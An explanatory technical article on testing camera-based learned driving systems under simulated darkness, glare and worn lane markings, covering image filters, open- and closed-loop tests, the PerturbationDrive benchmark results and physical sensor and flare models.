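# Testing learned driving systems in simulated darkness, glare and worn lane markings

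## How a camera-based driving system is tested under poor visibility

A learned driving policy is a trained neural network that turns sensor input into steering and speed commands, or into a planned path. Many such policies depend mainly on cameras, which provide less usable information at night, in glare from a low sun, or on roads with worn lane markings. This loss is called perception degradation. Developers want to know how a policy drives in these conditions before they release it, but road testing is slow. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, puts the distance needed to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers at hundreds of millions of kilometres. A software change can then require new evidence, and test drivers cannot repeat a run under exactly the same setting sun.

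Developers create poor visibility artificially. They apply a perturbation, a controlled change to an image or simulated scene, and observe how the system responds. They usually repeat the test at several severity levels, from slight dimming to near darkness.

### From camera frame to steering command

Lane keeping assist, which detects lane markings and steers the car to stay between them, usually divides the work between a lane detector and a separate controller. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) describes the sequence for systems that keep the car in the middle of its lane. A neural network receives the camera frame and outputs the positions of the lane lines. Some networks classify every pixel as line or background, while others fit a curve. The software takes the midline between the left and right lines as the path, the controller calculates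 a steering angle that brings the car onto that path, and the steering system turns the wheels. The controller never receives the image. If glare hides the left line of the car's lane and the detector still finds the far line of the next lane, the software may use that far line to calculate the midline, and the controller would then accurately steer the car too far left.

An end-to-end policy uses a single network to turn camera images into driving commands. The chip maker NVIDIA built an early example, DAVE-2, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) presented in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. Each frame from a single front camera passes through a layer that normalises it, five convolutional layers that extract visual features, and three further layers that combine the features into one number, 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres. (The inverse is convenient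 because a car going straight has an infinite turning radius, while 1/*r* passes through zero.) The system ran at 30 frames per second. It was trained only on the steering of human drivers, without labelled lane lines, and it has no lane-line output to inspect. A tester who darkens the image can see that the steering changes, but cannot easily tell whether the network failed to detect the road or detected it and steered badly.

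A vision-language-action model builds its policy on a model trained on images and text. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) converts images from several cameras and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units that a language model processes. It uses these to generate a short written line of reasoning about the scene, then a path of 64 points spaced a tenth of a second apart, which covers a little over six seconds of driving. The model represents the path as a series of accelerations and curvatures, which keeps the path within what a car can physically do. Testers can read the reasoning, but the path may be poor even when the reasoning is sensible.

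Such models do not always produce a new plan for every frame. Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds per plan in road tests. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports that the later Alpamayo 1.5 took 717 milliseconds on a single graphics processor, and 151 after optimisation. At 50 km/h, a car travels about ten metres in 717 milliseconds. The model may miss a flash of glare shorter than that, or the flash may distort a plan that the car then follows for ten metres.

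### Three places to introduce the degradation

A camera turns light from the scene into an array of pixel values. A tester can alter the scene, the camera or the pixel values.

The first method is to simulate the scene. In a three-dimensional simulator such as CARLA, a widely used open-source program, the tester can lower the sun, switch off street lamps or fade the lane paint. If the simulator models retroreflectivity, which is how strongly a marking returns headlight light towards the vehicle it came from, the tester can reduce that too. The program renders a new image from each position of the car, so shadows and the reach of the headlights change consistently as the car moves. The images are only as accurate as the simulator's description of the lamps and surfaces. When Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners at nine companies for *In the Driver's Seat*, lighting, shadows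 and sensor behaviour came up as costly or difficult to reproduce. The practitioners also reported that physical materials and reflections remain a problem in newer techniques that rebuild scenes from real recordings.

The next component is the camera model, which simulates the lens, sensor and image processing. Many fast simulators leave most of this out and assume an ideal pinhole camera, which according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) omits lens flare, colour fringing and the distortion that arises when a sensor reads out its rows one after another. A correctly placed simulated sun may therefore cause no veiling glare, which is light scattered inside a lens that spreads over the image and lowers its contrast. A proper camera model can add this effect, along with sensor noise in the dark and the delay of automatic exposure, but it cannot correct errors in the simulated scene, such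 as headlights that are too bright.

Finally, the tester can alter the finished image by lowering its pixel values, laying a bright patch over it or painting out the markings. This takes little effort and works on real recordings, so the image keeps the real asphalt, traffic and camera imperfections. But a darkened noon photograph still has noon shadows and no headlight beams on the road, and no filter can recover detail where the original sensor saturated to pure white. Testers can also easily alter an image too much, so they look for a valid perturbation, one that leaves enough in the image to determine the correct driving action. Generative models can repaint the entire picture as night, including headlights, but they derive the light from patterns in their training images rather than calculating where it would fall.

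### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the policy processes a fixed set of recorded or rendered images, and its output does not affect which image comes next. The tester compares each output with a reference, often what a human driver did at that moment. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the vehicle and so determines the next image. A plain recording allows only open-loop testing, because it shows only the views along the human driver's path. Bojarski and colleagues built an early simulator that allowed closed-loop testing from recordings. It warped each frame to approximate the view from the position to which the network had steered, assuming flat ground, and reset the virtual car whenever it strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Mütsch, Gremmelmaier and colleagues (2023), in *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation*, survey its successors, which use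 neural networks to synthesise new viewpoints from real recordings. Their images generally look more realistic than those from a game engine, but the tester has less control over the scene.

The two kinds of test can disagree because small errors accumulate. Suppose a car travels at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, with a camera that records 30 frames per second. Worn paint makes the system misjudge the direction of the lane by 1°, always to the same side, and the car follows the misjudged direction. It moves sideways at 8.3 × sin 1°, or about 0.15 metres per second. That is 5 millimetres per frame, too little to notice, but the car is a metre off centre after seven seconds and 1.5 metres off after a little more than ten.

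If a flash of glare instead causes an error of 5° for six frames, a fifth of a second, the car moves 8.3 × 0.2 × sin 5° to the side, again about 0.15 metres. It drifts little further, because the following frames are clear and the system steers it back to the centre with a slight wobble.

| | Steady error | Brief error |
|---|---|---|
| Error in direction | 1° in every frame | 5° in six frames |
| Frames over a limit of 2.5° | none | six |
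| Sideways movement during the error | 0.15 m every second | 0.15 m in total |
| Position after ten seconds | about 1.5 m off centre | near the centre |

The 2.5° limit comes from *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021). They calculated that an error of this size, held for 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, displaces a car by about a metre, and they applied the limit to the average error over a whole run. When the limit is applied to single frames, as in the table, the dangerous error falls within it and the harmless one exceeds it.

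The steady case assumes that the misjudgement persists while the car drifts. If the detector picks up the line again as the car approaches it, the system will steer the car back. The drift can also get worse, because a policy trained only on well-centred human driving was not trained on views from the edge of the lane. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets. For this reason, Bojarski and colleagues added shifted and rotated images to their training data, each labelled with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. Only a closed-loop test can show whether the car recovers or drifts further.

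Brief errors can also be harmful. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models in CARLA and looked closely at two with similar prediction errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one, typically because it mistimed a turn or took it in the wrong direction. Theensuing steering record of the model that crashed showed a large, short error in a bend. The researchers also tried to build the arithmetic above into an open-loop score by adding up errors over successive frames, but this score predicted driving success no better than the plain absolute error.

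Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often open-loop and closed-loop tests give different results. They ran three steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios each, once open-loop and once closed-loop. A network failed the open-loop test if its average steering error reached 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car strayed about a metre from the lane centre. The results differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios, depending on the network. In 150 of these 152 cases, the network passed the open-loop test but strayed in the closed-loop one. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° in every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre.

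Those networks date from 2016 and are small by present standards, but the problem persists. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for newer systems. Across seven methods, the usual open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human one, had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving scores. A newer open-loop score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road and rewards progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores across eight methods. But the method ranked third in open loop came fifth in closed loop, where it drove cautiously and lost points for being slow. In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, longer training on recorded driving gave the lowest open-loop error among comparable variants but added the most at-fault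 failures in closed loop. Open-loop scores therefore provide some evidence of how methods rank, but little evidence of how much one method's driving deteriorates as the image degrades.

### Reality gap, fidelity, realism and robustness

Closed-loop tests in a simulator are still subject to the reality gap, which is the difference between a result or observation in simulation and its real counterpart. Lambertenghi and colleagues complain that the vocabulary researchers use to discuss this gap varies from field to field. Fidelity means how accurately a model reproduces chosen, measurable properties of the real thing, such as the contrast between paint and asphalt thirty metres ahead under low beam. Realism is a looser term for how much an image or scenario resembles real ones, either to people or by a statistical measure. An image can be accurate in a chosen property without looking realistic,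 as when a crude grey rendering has exactly the right paint contrast. AKG realistic-looking generated night street may also have its lane line half a metre out of place. Robustness is a property of the driving system, meaning how stable its behaviour remains under perturbation, and a policy can be robust to simulated darkness that doesn't resemble any real night.

The fidelity a simulator needs also depends on what is being tested. Song and colleagues interviewed practitioners who pointed out that a simulator adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception. This is a problem for work on darkness and glare because the appearance of the image is what is being tested.

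When a simulation is easier than real driving, it creates false confidence because real failures go undetected. For example, a policy may pass a low-sun test in a simulator whose lens never scatters light. A simulation that adds difficulties absent from real driving produces false alarms, and engineers spend their time on defects of the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous and harder to notice, because a passed test gives no one a reason to look further.

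How closely errors on simulated images match those on real images can vary between networks. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences with real ones that had similar steering. For two of their networks, the average errors on the simulated and real sequences were within 2.5° of each other in about 96% of the pairs. For the third, they were that close in only 66%, and in every mismatch the error was larger on the simulated images, which suggests false alarms. The researchers concluded that simulated data can reliably replace real data in such tests. However, their real recordings showed only sunny weather, so the comparison supports that conclusion for sunshine but doesn't test it for rain, fog or darkness.

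### Two questions for every case

The value of a result from degraded images depends on whether the degradation resembles the real one, and in which measurable respects. It also matters whether the test measured driving or only perception, because a lower detection score does not necessarily mean worse steering. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that tests of a single model do not capture how perception, planning and control interact.

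A common benchmark for lane detectors counts a point on a line as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true position. A car can stay centred despite larger errors if the detected lines run parallel to the real ones. The benchmark also gives every line in view the same weight, although missing a line of the car's own lane is far more serious than missing one beyond it. When Sato and Chen attacked several detectors with simulated dirty patches on the road, one detector scored higher on accuracy than another but led the car further from the lane centre.

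How realistically a test simulates poor visibility is independent of whether it examines the car's driving. A test that adds carefully measured glare to still images and counts the lines the system detects can reproduce real glare accurately, but it doesn't examine steering. Applying a crude darkening filter in a closed-loop test does show how the car responds, though the simulated darkness may not resemble any real night.

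## Filters applied to camera images

The simplest way to degrade a camera image is to apply one formula to all of its pixels. Two testing tools did this to photographs taken from moving cars. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) raised or lowered every pixel value by the same amount and looked for frames on which similar networks disagreed. A network based on DAVE-2 correctly steered left on one frame, but steered right, towards the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) added a constant to every pixel to change the brightness and multiplied every pixel by a constant to change the contrast. It counted an error when a network's steering deviated from the human driver's by much more than it did on unaltered images. Across three networks, it counted 144 errors from brightness changes and 43 from contrast changes. Both tools ran open-loop tests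 on still images, and DeepTest's brightness and contrast settings only made the images brighter.

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) compared far more filters in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* and also ran them in closed loop. They released the filters as a software library called PerturbationDrive.

### Which filters the benchmark kept

The researchers searched a database of peer-reviewed articles and a preprint server for work on neural networks, image perturbations and driver assistance, and found 2,943 papers. They ranked these by citations and date, then read them in order until ten studies in a row had added nothing new. They compiled a catalogue of 38 types of perturbation from twenty sources. It includes noise, blur, weather, distortions such as pixelation, geometric changes such as rotation, drawn patterns such as black zigzag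 lines, colour changes, and whole-image changes made by generative networks.

They then inspected each type by hand and kept only valid perturbations. If a filter has pushed the road out of the picture, a steering error doesn't show a fault in the network, because a human driver could not have steered correctly either. Rotation failed this check because a large angle turns the scene upside down. Shearing pushes parts of the image out of the frame, and reflection adds a flipped copy of it. Tian and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with a 30° rotation, after which a program cannot easily work out the correct steering.

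The researchers rejected the generative types for a different reason. CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one domain to another, works only on images that resemble its training data, so it does not suit driving scenes in general. Style transfer exaggerates textures and shifts colours until the scene looks unreal. (The catalogue has no entry for diffusion models, a newer way of generating images.)

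One more type, zoom blur, was too slow to use. In a closed-loop test, the filter has to finish each frame before the next one arrives, which at 30 frames per second leaves 33.3 milliseconds. Most filters took less than 10 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop processor, but zoom blur took 95.6. Excluding it left 32 types.

The check was not equally strict throughout. The driving tests kept translation, which shifts the whole image. A sideways shift makes the view from a centred car resemble the view from a car that has drifted, so a person who saw only the shifted image would also steer wrongly. Some failures under translation may therefore be false alarms.

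The researchers also set the severity levels by eye. They strengthened each filter until they could no longer understand the scene, took the setting just below that point as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a more careful procedure for a later version of the library. Three assessors worked independently, then agreed to set the threshold at the point where a person could no longer confidently infer an appropriate driving action from the image.

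### What the filters do to the pixels

Most of the noise, blur and weather filters also appear in ImageNet-C, an earlier benchmark of degraded photographs for image classifiers. The software package YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, which gives the exact operations. PerturbationDrive sets its own filter strengths, so the constants below illustrate the operations but are not its settings. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. In the examples, asphalt has a value of 0.3 and a lane line has a value of 0.6.

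**Brightness.** The filter adds between 0.1 (level 1) and 0.5 (level 5) to every pixel's brightness and caps the result at 1. At level 3, the asphalt rises to 0.6 and the line to 0.9, so they still differ by 0.3. At level 5, the asphalt reaches 0.8 and the line is capped at 1, so they differ by only 0.2. The filter destroys detail only where pixels saturate, and this version cannot darken an image.

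**Contrast.** The filter subtracts the image's average value from each pixel, multiplies the remainder by a factor between 0.4 (level 1) and 0.05 (level 5), and adds the average back. The difference between line and asphalt falls from 0.3 to 0.12 at level 1 and to 0.015 at level 5, or about four steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe their contrast filter as doing the opposite, increasing differences in luminance.

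**Fog.** The filter adds a random, cloud-like texture and rescales the result, so the original scene keeps about 40% of its strength at level 1 and 25% at level 5. The texture does not vary with distance, whereas real fog hides the far end of the road first.

**Noise.** Gaussian noise adds an independent random number, with a standard deviation between 0.08 and 0.38, to every pixel value. At the highest noise level, the typical error is larger than the difference in brightness between a lane line and the asphalt. Poisson noise grows with pixel brightness and imitates photon noise, the random variation in the light that reaches a sensor. Impulse noise sets between 3% and 27% of the values to pure black or white.

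**Blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Defocus blur averages over a disc with a radius of 3 to 10 pixels. With the largest disc, a distant lane line three pixels wide keeps about a fifth of its contrast with the asphalt.

### Results for segmentation and for driving

One of the two systems the researchers tested was SegFormer, a transformer network that assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, vehicle or traffic light, a task called segmentation. They trained it on rendered street scenes in clear weather, then tested it on images of a different scene, filtered at all five levels. They scored each class by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover. A perfect score is 1, and SegFormer averaged 0.66 on unfiltered images. This component-level test measures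 perception without any driving.

The other system was a version of DAVE-2 that controlled the throttle as well as the steering, combining lane keeping with adaptive cruise control. It learned from a human driver to stay in the right-hand lane while driving as fast as possible. The researchers trained it separately for two simulators. Udacity simulates friction at the wheels to move the car. The Donkey Car simulator, which simulates a 1:16 scale model car, calculates the car's position directly from its current motion and the commands it receives.

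Without filters, the system completed all ten test roads in both simulators. Each filter then had 50 runs per simulator, one at each of five severity levels on each road. A run failed if the car left its lane or did not finish within 200 seconds. For successful runs, the researchers measured jitter, which is how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changed, relative to lane width.

| Filter | Segmentation score, average | Segmentation score, worst level | Runs completed, Udacity | Runs completed, Donkey Car |
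|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | – | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 0.65 | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 | 90% | 52% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.29 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 0.56 | 30% | 96% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 0.23 | 86% | 98% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 0.21 | 96% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 0.57 | 0.47 | 96% | 100% |
| Motion blur | 0.63 | 0.58 | 84% | 94% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 0.34 | 24% | 82% |
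| Translation | not tested | not tested | 20% | 64% |

Brightness was one of the milder filters. In Udacity it caused four failures in 50 runs, with the car leaving its lane three times and running out of time once. In Donkey Car the car left its lane twice. Contrast caused five failures in Udacity but 24 in Donkey Car, where the car left its lane 17 times and ran out of time seven times. The car also drove less steadily in successful runs, with jitter more than four times its normal value under either filter in both simulators.

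The effect of severity depended on the filter. SegFormer scored 0.67 at the least harmful level of fog and 0.29 at the most harmful, while its score under brightness hardly changed. In the driving tests, the reported spread of success rates across the five levels was 197 for contrast in Donkey Car and 8 for brightness. The researchers label this spread a standard deviation, but a standard deviation of percentages between 0 and 100 cannot be as high as 197. The gap between the two figures is still large enough to show that the contrast failures clustered at certain levels. An average of 52% therefore combines settings at which the system mostly coped with others at which it mostly failed.

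The most harmful filters also differed between the simulators. In Udacity they were translation, false colour (which swaps, inverts or averages the colour channels) and snow. In Donkey Car, rescaling the image, scrambling its spatial frequencies and increasing its colour saturation tied at 46%. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the different car dynamics are the likely reason, but they also trained the system on different images for each simulator, and the experiment cannot separate the two. A result such as "contrast is dangerous" therefore applies only to the trained network and simulator tested.

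The segmentation scores did not predict the driving results well. Impulse noise cut the average score by 38% but barely affected driving, while the contrast filter left the score unchanged but caused nearly half of the Donkey Car runs to fail. Eleven filters kept the average score within 0.01 of normal, yet completion rates under them ranged from 52% to 100% in Udacity and from 46% to 100% in Donkey Car. These results don't isolate the effect of closing the loop, because the two tests used different networks, tasks and images. Ul Haq and colleagues ran the same steering networks in both open and closed loop, so their comparison is better evidence of that effect. The benchmark does show that a developer cannot use one network's segmentation scores to decide under which filters another network can drive safely.

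### Retraining on filtered images

Developers can also use the filters to train a network. Tian and colleagues retrained one steering network on images with added fog and rain, which reduced its mean squared error from 0.18 to 0.10 on foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on rainy ones. However, they had made the test images with the same filters. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran a harder test by retraining on filtered images and then testing in weather that the simulator itself rendered.

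For driving, the researchers first trained DAVE-2 on data from a conventional controller that follows a known path. The network then drove two new roads in Udacity under every filter and severity level, while the controller ran in the background and recorded the correct commands for each position the car reached. These recordings included how to return to the lane centre, as did the shifted images in the original DAVE-2's training data. The researchers trained the network for one more pass on these recordings, then compared it with the earlier version on a separate set of roads.

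| Simulated condition | Failures before | Failures after | Reported success before | Reported success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 3 | 64% | 78% |
| Fog | 12 | 6 | 14% | 57% |
| Rain | 8 | 3 | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | 9 | 3 | 35% | 78% |
| Dawn | 6 | 5 | 57% | 64% |
| Moonshine | 11 | 3 | 21% | 78% |
| Starry | 11 | 3 | 21% | 78% |
| Dark/overcast | 7 | 2 | 5% | 85% |

The researchers highlight the gain in the darkest condition, from 5% to 85%, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. They describe 15 test roads, but every other percentage in the table fits a total of 14, and seven failures on 14 roads make a success rate of 50%. If the figure is 50%, the largest gains are those under moonshine and starlight, from three completed roads to eleven.

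These are substantial improvements, and the catalogue contains no rain filter or rendered night that could have prepared the network for those conditions directly. But some of the gain must have come from something other than the filters. Success also rose in clear weather, and the retrained network had driven two additional roads and learned from its own mistakes on them. The researchers did not train a comparison network on the same roads without filters, so how much of the gain came from the filters is unknown. The retrained network also drove less smoothly, with jitter rising from 2.32% to 5.20% in clear weather and increasing in every other condition except fog.

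SegFormer's score also rose after retraining on filtered images at maximum severity, from 0.365 to 0.520 in rendered fog, from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain, and from 0.663 to 0.718 in clear weather.

Further training of newer planners on degraded images can improve path accuracy but increase collisions. In *RoCA* (2025), further training of an end-to-end planner on low-light images with known correct paths reduced its average path error from 0.577 to 0.547 metres, but its collision rate rose from 0.145% to 0.228%. Further training on motion-blurred images reduced both. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adapts the planner during the test instead. Under a brightness filter, this reversed about a quarter of the loss in path accuracy and a third of the increase in collisions.

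### Moving and targeted filters

The filters in the 2025 benchmark treat each frame separately. Gaussian noise, for example, draws new random numbers for every frame, so the errors it causes may point left in one frame and right in the next, and partly cancel. A raindrop on the lens covers the same part of the view for many frames, so it can cause a steady error that carries a car out of its lane.

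The 2026 version of PerturbationDrive therefore adds perturbations that stay consistent over time. Some are video overlays, for which the library takes a clip of rain, snow, smoke or glare filmed in front of a green screen, makes the green transparent and lays the clip over the camera images frame by frame. Severity is the opacity of the overlay, from 20% to 100%. Other perturbations simulate drops and snowflakes on the lens as particles, updating each one's position, size and velocity at every frame so that they drift across the view instead of flickering. Both methods work with any simulator because they need only the finished image. For the same reason, an overlay has no connection to the scene, so a glare clip keeps playing even when the car turns away from the sun and real glare would move across the image and disappear.

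The library can also restrict a filter to the regions that most influence the network's output. It uses GradCAM to estimate how much each part of the image contributes to that output, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester selects the pixels above a threshold, or a chosen percentage with the highest values, and the program creates a mask *M* that is 1 for those pixels and 0 elsewhere. The test image is *M* × *F* + (1 − *M*) × *I*, calculated pixel by pixel, where *I* is the original image and *F* is the filtered one. For example, the lane markings might be blurred while the rest of the image stays sharp. Testers can also mask the least influential regions or random ones for comparison. If blurring the sky changes the steering as much as blurring the markings does, either the map is wrong or the network depends on something it should ignore.

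Targeted filters are meant to find the worst case. Real dirt and rain do not selectively cover the most important pixels, so a high failure rate under a targeted filter does not estimate how often a car would fail on the road.

Testers cannot run every combination of filter, severity level and road. In its simplest mode, the tool raises each filter's severity until the car fails, which gives the lowest failing level, and then moves on to the next filter. It can also use an evolutionary search, which varies the road, filter and severity together and keeps the combinations that produce the worst driving. To make this search possible, Leonhard and colleagues first ranked 49 perturbations by their effect on DAVE-2 in 2,450 simulated scenarios. Given how much the two simulators disagreed in the earlier benchmark, a ranking based on one network may guide the search poorly for another.

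### Severity by eye and uniform darkness

Setting the maximum filter level by human judgement is useful because a person could still drive below that level, so a network's failure there counts as a fault. But the levels have no physical unit. Level 3 of a brightness filter does not correspond to a specific lux value on the road or height of the sun, so nobody can look up how often a car in Munich or Phoenix would encounter it.

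Filters set to the same level also do not affect a network equally. The top level of every filter is designed to fall just short of the point where people can no longer make out the scene. At their worst levels, Gaussian noise cut SegFormer's score by about two-thirds, while brightness cut it by 0.01. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that equal nominal levels may affect models differently.

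Levels from different papers are even harder to compare. *RESBev* (2026), which tests perception for driving, has three levels of darkness that multiply the pixel values by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, so the first dims the image slightly and the other two are much darker but almost the same. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial search-and-rescue images, defines its levels better. It states them in physical units where possible, and checks that a measurable property of the images changes in the intended direction at every step. Even so, its levels don't correspond to particular real incidents.

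These filters apply the same formula to every pixel, which is a more serious problem for tests of night driving. If a lane line has a pixel value of 200 at noon, the asphalt 100 and the grass verge 80, multiplying by 0.3 turns these into 60, 30 and 24. The line is still twice as bright as the asphalt, at both ten and eighty metres ahead, and software that rescales each image to a standard brightness could undo nearly all of the change. On a real unlit road, the headlights keep the nearby line bright, but the distant line fades as the beam weakens, and the verge may be too dark for the sensor to record anything that rescaling could recover. A gamma-based night filter darkens mid-tones more than highlights, but it still treats two pixels of equal value alike wherever they lie in the scene.

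*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) tests a driving agent in closed loop in CARLA, using a glare filter that whitens the entire frame and erases most of the visual information. A low sun usually leaves part of the road visible, and the difficulty is to drive using what remains, so a filter that erases this much is not a valid perturbation.

Leonhard and colleagues defend filters as practical. Nobody can collect examples of every condition in advance, and realistic bad weather in a simulator often requires assets made specifically for that simulator. A filter works on any dataset and in any simulator that delivers images, and it runs fast enough for closed-loop tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that even plainly unrealistic filters helped their networks in rendered weather. The documentation of another toolkit, NRTK's *Extreme Illumination Simulation Module*, recommends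 a uniform brightness filter for early screening but states that the filter does not model the full behaviour of light.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared how segmentation networks performed under filters like those in ImageNet-C and on ACDC, a dataset of real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Average performance under the filters correlated with performance on the real images, and the paper concludes that filters are a reliable proxy. This supports using a broad set of filters to choose between perception networks. It gives weaker support for using any single filter as a substitute for night, because individual filters matched real conditions to differing degrees and the study did not test driving.

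## Physical models of night and glare

A physical model starts with the light in the scene and calculates what a particular lens and sensor would record, whereas a filter alters a finished image. In *ISETHDR*, Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) built such a model for night roads and tunnels and released it with 2,000 simulated scenes of country roads that contain vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and deer. HDR stands for high dynamic range, a large ratio between the brightest and darkest parts of a scene. At night, a headlight can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas near it, and most sensors cannot record both in one exposure.

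### From the scene to the digital image

The calculation begins with scene radiance, the amount of light that each visible point sends towards the camera at each wavelength. Liu and colleagues computed it by ray tracing, which follows the paths of light between lamps, surfaces and camera. They rendered every scene four times, once for each group of lights: the sky, headlights, street lamps, and other lamps such as tail lights. Light from separate sources adds up, so the radiance of the whole scene is a weighted sum:

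*L* = *w*₁*L*(sky) + *w*₂*L*(headlights) + *w*₃*L*(street lamps) + *w*₄*L*(other lamps)

A tester turns day into night by reducing the light from the sky and leaving the headlights unchanged, whereas a brightness filter dims both. The physical model represents headlights as glowing surfaces with a limited beam angle. Some simulations instead use point-like spotlights, which light the road but do not appear in the image, so they cannot cause glare in the camera.

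The model next simulates the lens. At each position in the lens opening, it calculates *w* = *a* × exp(*i*φ), where φ describes how the glass distorts the light wave and *a* describes how much light passes, which depends on the shape of the opening and on dust and scratches. The squared magnitude of the Fourier transform of *w* gives the point spread function, which is the pattern that a single point of light forms on the sensor. The program replaces every point in the scene with a copy of this pattern, scaled to the point's brightness, and adds up the copies. The faint outer part of the pattern makes no visible difference around a dim point, but around a headlight it can be brighter than the road.

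The sensor model then converts the light at each pixel into the electrons that photons release when they strike the silicon. Large parts of a night scene have a luminance of 1 to 10 candelas per square metre. At that luminance, a pixel 1 to 3 micrometres wide captures only a few dozen photons during a 16-millisecond exposure through a lens at about f/4.

The model then adds noise. Photon noise, the random variation in the arriving light, has a standard deviation of √*N* for an average of *N* electrons. The circuit that reads the pixel adds read noise, which does not depend on the light. Heat also releases some electrons, even in complete darkness, and pixels differ slightly in sensitivity.

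The model then rounds the voltages to digital values. Each pixel measures only one colour, so software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. It then balances the colours and applies a tone curve, which usually brightens the shadows.

### Why a darkened day image is too clean

If a pixel collects *N* electrons and the read noise is *r* electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is

*N* / √(*N* + *r*²)

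| Electrons collected | Total noise, for *r* = 5 | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 11 | 9 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

Suppose asphalt yields 10 electrons per pixel and a lane line yields 20. The line is twice as bright on average, but if a program compares one pixel from each, the asphalt pixel will be brighter about one time in eight. At 10,000 and 20,000 electrons, this practically never happens.

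Multiplying a daytime image by 0.01 does not reproduce the noise of a real low-light image. A signal of 10,000 electrons with noise of 100 becomes a signal of 100 with noise of 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is still 100. A camera that had collected only 100 electrons would have a ratio of 9, so the darkened image is about eleven times too clean. If the software rounds the result to whole numbers, the 256 levels of an ordinary image shrink to four, but this loss of detail produces flat patches instead of grain.

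A tester can add noise to an image after darkening it. *NPSim* (2025), a project to relight daytime driving photographs as night, uses Gaussian noise with a variance of β₁*I* + β₂, where *I* is the pixel's brightness. The first term represents photon noise and the second read noise, and both constants come from measurements on pairs of noisy and clean night photographs. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) uses a similar approximation and states that the approximation requires enough photons. At an average of two electrons, for example, a Gaussian model of photon noise gives an impossible negative count about 8% of the time.

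The original camera also limits how well added noise can simulate other conditions. *VisionSIM* (2026) simulated a photon-counting sensor from ordinary video and found that the result depended on the quality of the source camera. Rendering the scene from a three-dimensional model avoided this source of error.

### Flare and the choice of exposure

Flare is light that reaches the wrong part of the sensor. Scattering flare comes from the edge of the lens opening and from dust and scratches, and often forms streaks around a lamp. Reflective flare comes from light that bounces between the glass surfaces inside the lens. A modern coating reflects less than 1% of the light, and the light must bounce at least twice to reach the sensor, so each pair of surfaces contributes less than one part in 10,000. However, a lens made of six separate pieces of glass has 12 surfaces, and so 66 pairs. And if a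 lamp is 100,000 times as bright as the road, a ten-thousandth of its light is still ten times as bright as the road, unless the reflection spreads over a larger area than the lamp. Liu and colleagues simulate scattering flare but not reflective flare, which they list as future work.

A camera can reduce the effect of flare by shortening the exposure, but it then collects less light from the dark parts of the scene. The Google Pixel 4a, the phone that the researchers used for comparison, has little room for this adjustment. *Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes* (Lyu, Goossens and colleagues, 2022) gives the phone's pixels a capacity of 6,000 electrons and a read noise that works out at about 3 electrons. The ratio between the two is about 2,000, far below the scene's 100,000.

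This example uses these two values with invented amounts of light. One pixel shows a cyclist's dark sleeve, well away from a headlight. Another shows the cyclist's shoulder close to the headlight, where scattered light adds eight electrons for every electron produced by light from the shoulder.

| Exposure | Sleeve: electrons | Sleeve: signal-to-noise | Shoulder: cyclist + flare electrons | Shoulder: signal-to-noise |
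|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 10 | 2.3 | 100 + 800 | 3.3 |
| 10 ms | 20 | 3.7 | 200 + 1,600 | 4.7 |
| 20 ms | 40 | 5.7 | 400 + 3,200 | 6.7 |
| 40 ms | 80 | 8.5 | pixel full | none |

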